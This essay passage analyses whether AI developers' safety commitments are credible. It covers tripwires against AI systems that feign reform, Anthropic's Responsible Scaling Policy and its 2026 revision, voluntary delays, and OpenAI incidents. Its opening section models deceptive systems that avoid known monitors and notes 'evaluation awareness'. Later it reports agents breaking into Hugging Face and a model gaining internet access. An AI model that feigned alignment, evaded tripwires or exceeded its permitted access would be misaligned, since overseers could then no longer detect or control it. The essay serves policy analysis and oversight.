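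Accepting the developer's tripwire is weak evidence that a system has reformed if refusal would mean retraining or shutdown, because a system feigning reform would accept too. The developer could also install the tripwire whatever the system answered, so the question may be a formality. To make the answer informative, the developer would have to offer an alternative that a feigning system would prefer, such as less important work with no tripwire. The system would also have to believe that it could choose this without being retrained for it. Even then, a more capable successor might not keep to the present system's answer.

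A tripwire that the system doesn't know about can't deter it, but silence from such a tripwire is much better evidence. Take a developer who starts with even odds that the system is sincere. Over a month of work, a sincere system has a 98% chance of leaving the tripwire silent, since an honest mistake sometimes looks like tampering. A feigning system that is unaware of the tripwire has a 30% chance of leaving it silent. After a silent month, the probability that the system is sincere is

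(0.98 × 0.5) ÷ (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5) = 0.49 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.77

If the system knows about the tripwire, a feigning one will nearly always avoid it. With a 97% chance of silence from a feigning system, the probability becomes

(0.98 × 0.5) ÷ (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.5) = 0.49 ÷ 0.975 ≈ 0.50

The developer may not know which of these cases applies. In the middle row of the table, a feigning system has a 50% chance of having noticed the tripwire.

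| Does the system know about the tripwire? | Chance that a feigning system leaves it silent | Chance of sincerity after silence | Chance of sincerity after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 30% | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Perhaps (even chance) | 63.5% | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Yes | 97% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The last column matters to a developer deciding how to respond to an alarm. About 36 of every 100 systems would set off a secret tripwire, and 35 of those would be feigning reform. Only two or three in 100 would set off a known tripwire, and two in five of those alarms would come from sincere systems. A developer who investigates alarms from a known tripwire will therefore often find an honest mistake, and may become slower to act on the next alarm.

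Developers have reason to think they are often in the middle row. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, warned in its first safety policy that a future model with bad aims might know enough about its situation to hide its abilities in some tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its safety case, the possibility that "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is in a test, is more common than the company believes. A developer who takes a silent tripwire to mean 0.77 when the system may well have noticed it is overconfident.

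A secret tripwire isn't self-binding, however, because the system never chose it. It would be self-binding if the system agreed in advance to any tripwires its developer set, without learning where they were. This might protect people well, since a feigning system that suspected every file of having a tripwire would have reason to leave them all alone. But the more it suspected, the closer the developer would come to the situation in the bottom row of the table.

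### If-then commitments

Karnofsky's tripwires form the "if" half of an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated precaution if an AI system reaches a stated capability. Karnofsky's earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment gives an example. If a model's advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that users could not extract such advice and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal the model. A developer that could not do both should not release the model, or even store it.

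Karnofsky chose tripwires by looking for abilities that models might gain fairly soon and that could do enormous damage. He set the threshold at a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a smaller but real chance of one costing more than $100 billion. The risks also had to be difficult to guard against, since a company can wait until a problem looks plausible if the solution is quick and cheap. His six candidates include help with chemical and biological weapons, much cheaper mass persuasion, faster discovery of software flaws, and the automation of AI research itself.

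The definitive test of the weapons tripwire would ask amateurs to make and release a real weapon with the model's help, so nobody can run it. Karnofsky proposed designing "limit evals", the hardest tests that a developer could run in practice. One would check whether the model could guide an amateur all the way through a safe task that was just as difficult. Most tests in use in 2024 were far easier, such as questions about biology and chemistry. An easy test can show that a model is short of the tripwire, but not that it has reached it. The company making the promise often runs and interprets the tests too, so the promise may take effect only if the company itself reports that its model has reached the tripwire.

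In the primer, Karnofsky recommended if-then commitments as a compromise between people who expect dangerous abilities soon and people who doubt they will ever come. The doubters can agree because they expect to have to do little beyond the testing. This makes companies easier to persuade, but it also makes their promises weak signals. A company can make the promise whatever its values are if it expects never to reach the tripwire, or to rewrite the promise before it does. Outsiders learn more when a model comes close to the tripwire and the precautions begin to require time and money.

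By December 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks along these lines, and sixteen companies had announced plans to have one. The frameworks were all voluntary. Karnofsky thought regulators might one day enforce if-then commitments, but left enforcement out of the paper on tripwires.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it asked outsiders to rely on a promise about its own future conduct. The company was not trying to make up for past misconduct, but outsiders still had to ask who could cancel the promise, who would enforce it, and what they would learn if the company kept it.

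The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modelled on the American rules for handling dangerous germs. A model reached level 3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to put protections against theft in place before training such a model, and to release it only after experts had tried hard to get dangerous help from it and failed. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting British government proposals.

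Anthropic also planned to manage its finances so that it could afford the pause. It would test its models every three months and whenever the effective computing power behind them grew fourfold. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin. In a footnote, it said that even if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

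The company could still cancel all of this, and no outside body enforced the promise. Anthropic's board of directors could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. The company expected most changes to be small, but could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe.

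Anthropic's record under the policy was fairly good. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, though it judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. Outsiders might never have discovered them, so the admission counts in the company's favour. But Anthropic also doubled the interval between tests to six months, which shows how easily it could relax a rule it had found hard to keep.

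A more demanding test came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards, which required it to develop software that detects and blocks dangerous requests and answers. According to Anthropic (2026), models had come close to the thresholds without clearly passing them. A company that wanted only to look responsible could have used that uncertainty as a reason to wait. But Anthropic found that it could comply at reasonable cost, so this episode does not show what it would do if compliance meant falling behind its rivals.

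### The removal of the promise

The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December.

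| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to delay | Whenever a model needs safeguards that are not ready | If it has a clear lead and lacks a strong safety argument, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards and its own are weaker |
| Effect of a rival with weak safeguards | None, outside an extreme emergency | Anthropic need not delay unless it has a clear lead |
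| Who judges whether the condition holds | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, in consultation with the trust |

The promises in the right-hand column cover only "highly capable" models. A model qualifies only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, its promise lasts only until it stops believing the lead is significant. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it separately promises to maintain its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons.

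Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. This uncertainty also made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

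Anthropic's second reason was political. It had hoped that governments would respond as AI reached each threshold, but American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model from the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

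These reasons reflect a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Reiter described similar reasoning in governments that avoid binding alliances for fear of being drawn into the wrong war. Anthropic feared being bound to a pause that would greatly harm the company without making the world safer, and might even make the world more dangerous.

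Some outside analysts partly accept this argument. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments on paper that it won't follow. But GovAI also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Critics can add that Anthropic knew about competition when it accepted the pause commitment in 2023, since its footnote about other companies' models was meant to prevent a race to the bottom. The timing also looks bad, because a promise to stop is most useful when stopping requires a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that point approached. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, it announced that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was increasingly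 difficult to rule out with confidence that it had.

The new conditions may also rarely apply. Anthropic is bound by its lead only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model, and it will rarely have that evidence in a close race. It is bound by its rivals' example only if it has strong evidence that all of them are safe, so one careless rival is enough to release it.

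None of this proves that Anthropic was insincere in 2023. A company that never meant to pause would have dropped the promise once it became burdensome, but one that did mean to pause might also have dropped it after finding that neither its rivals nor the government had followed. Outsiders should therefore lower their estimate of Anthropic's sincerity somewhat, but much less than if it had secretly trained a model in breach of the rule, because it changed the promise openly and had not broken it first. The episode does support Hobbes's warning about people who can release themselves from their own promises, since anyone who counted on the pause in 2023 was relying on the company's continued willingness to be bound.

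### Publicity in place of a promise

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now relies more on disclosure. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls public but not binding, and it grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal system that found ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward scheme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. A company in this position could set easy goals and grade itself leniently, though this goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have missed it.

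The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. At least 200 employees see a complete version, so a misleading public version would be hard to keep secret. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, or if the trust asks for one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they publish their disagreements with it, but they cannot stop a model. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy normally decide whether to go ahead. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

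These reviews are better at providing evidence than at constraining the company. An outsider who has read the full report can tell the public whether the company's reasoning is sound, which the company's good conduct could not show. GovAI notes that the reports and the roadmap still rely largely on self-reporting.

Where a company sets its tripwire can matter as much as who monitors it. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count AI as having doubled the pace of progress if AI only kept progress at its usual pace by making up for a slowdown elsewhere, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It argued that the threshold should detect the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady pace does not suggest. This is reasonable, but it means that AI could take over much of the company's research without setting off the tripwire. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates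 AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Whether such a finding counts as a doubling depends partly on a definition that the company wrote and has revised more than once.

### Delays that Anthropic chose

Later in 2026 Anthropic slowed down voluntarily. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and recently paused the general release of new frontier models. It moved staff to security work during the delay, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

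Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was scathing about the offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing the company to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. He assumed, optimistically, that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days at the length Amodei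 recommends.

Amodei (2026) argues in defence, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable. Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely if they slow down enough. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step, and would stop if Anthropic came to believe that safe development was impossible. Amodei and Häggström therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous the next few years are and whether a company that stopped would slow anyone else.

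The six-week delay is better evidence of Anthropic's values than the 14-day wait. Six weeks is a long time in this industry, and the company can't recover the time. A 14-day wait is such a small sacrifice that a company with no interest in safety might accept it for the good publicity. Anthropic can cancel either measure, and it describes the wait as an experiment.

Amodei's account of how good practices spread makes all such gestures harder to interpret. When new employees join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in it. Customers and reporters can have a similar effect. If this is true, even a company that cares only about business has a reason to adopt responsible practices. The public would be safer, but it would learn less about which companies were sincere. Anthropic's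 shares began trading in November, so its managers now also have to consider investors, who may want either caution or speed.

Anthropic's decision to admit outsiders is harder to explain as publicity. In October, it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices independently, and it has begun working with evaluators who have access much like an employee's. Anthropic made this commitment alone and could end it. But outsiders would notice if the evaluators left and would probably suspect that they had found a problem, so cancelling would do some damage to its reputation.

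### Commitments to governments

A government could provide the enforcement these promises lack. In 2026 the White House worked on a framework for vetting frontier models before release and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish it, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Secrecy may keep sensitive test methods from people who would misuse them, but outsiders who don't know the terms can't judge whether a company has kept them or whether a careless company would have found them hard to accept.

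The White House has also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, advocated industry-wide measures similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. A company that already has such evaluators gives up nothing by endorsing them. Other companies can decline if the government only advocates the measure.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is closer to the bookkeeper's position because it has serious incidents to answer for. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported that the company announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

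In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also make an evidence-based argument that a model is safe, and the company reviews each model before its employees use it and again before the public does.

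The halt system is external enforcement for an AI system that cannot interfere with it, but it is only self-binding for OpenAI, because people at the company decide whether to order a halt and could remove the system altogether. The September pause had the same weakness. OpenAI decided when it was safe to resume, even though the incidents had called its judgement of safety into question.

A year without further incidents would mostly show that the barriers work, whatever the AI systems' aims. The pauses are better evidence about the company, because they slowed it down in a fast race when it could have just adopted new procedures. But OpenAI paused while outside investigators and officials were taking an interest in its conduct, and a company worried only about its reputation might have done the same.

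California has some power over OpenAI that the company cannot cancel. In October 2025 OpenAI reached an agreement with the state's attorney general that allowed it to restructure its business. Under the new arrangements, a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt the release of a model. OpenAI's board cannot vote to withdraw from the agreement, and the attorney general could sue over a breach. But the committee is part of OpenAI. The state can insist that the committee exists and has the power to halt a release, but has much less influence over how readily the committee uses that power.

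On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If California wins, OpenAI won't be able to waive the consequences, and the prospect of more lawsuits may make every AI company more careful. Like the bookkeeper's good conduct under audit, OpenAI's good conduct after a judgment would protect the public without revealing much about its values. A court also usually acts after the harm, which may be enough for a break-in at a website but would be too late for the catastrophes Karnofsky's tripwires are meant to prevent.

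OpenAI has called for mandatory rules, and Amodei has proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Rules that bound every leading company would remove much of Anthropic's reason for abandoning its promise to pause, since its rivals would have to slow down too. A sincere company therefore has good reason to want such rules, but an insincere one might also ask for them if it expected legislators to refuse or thought the rules would burden smaller competitors more. A company's support would be better evidence of sincerity if it backed a specific bill that would delay a model it was about to release.
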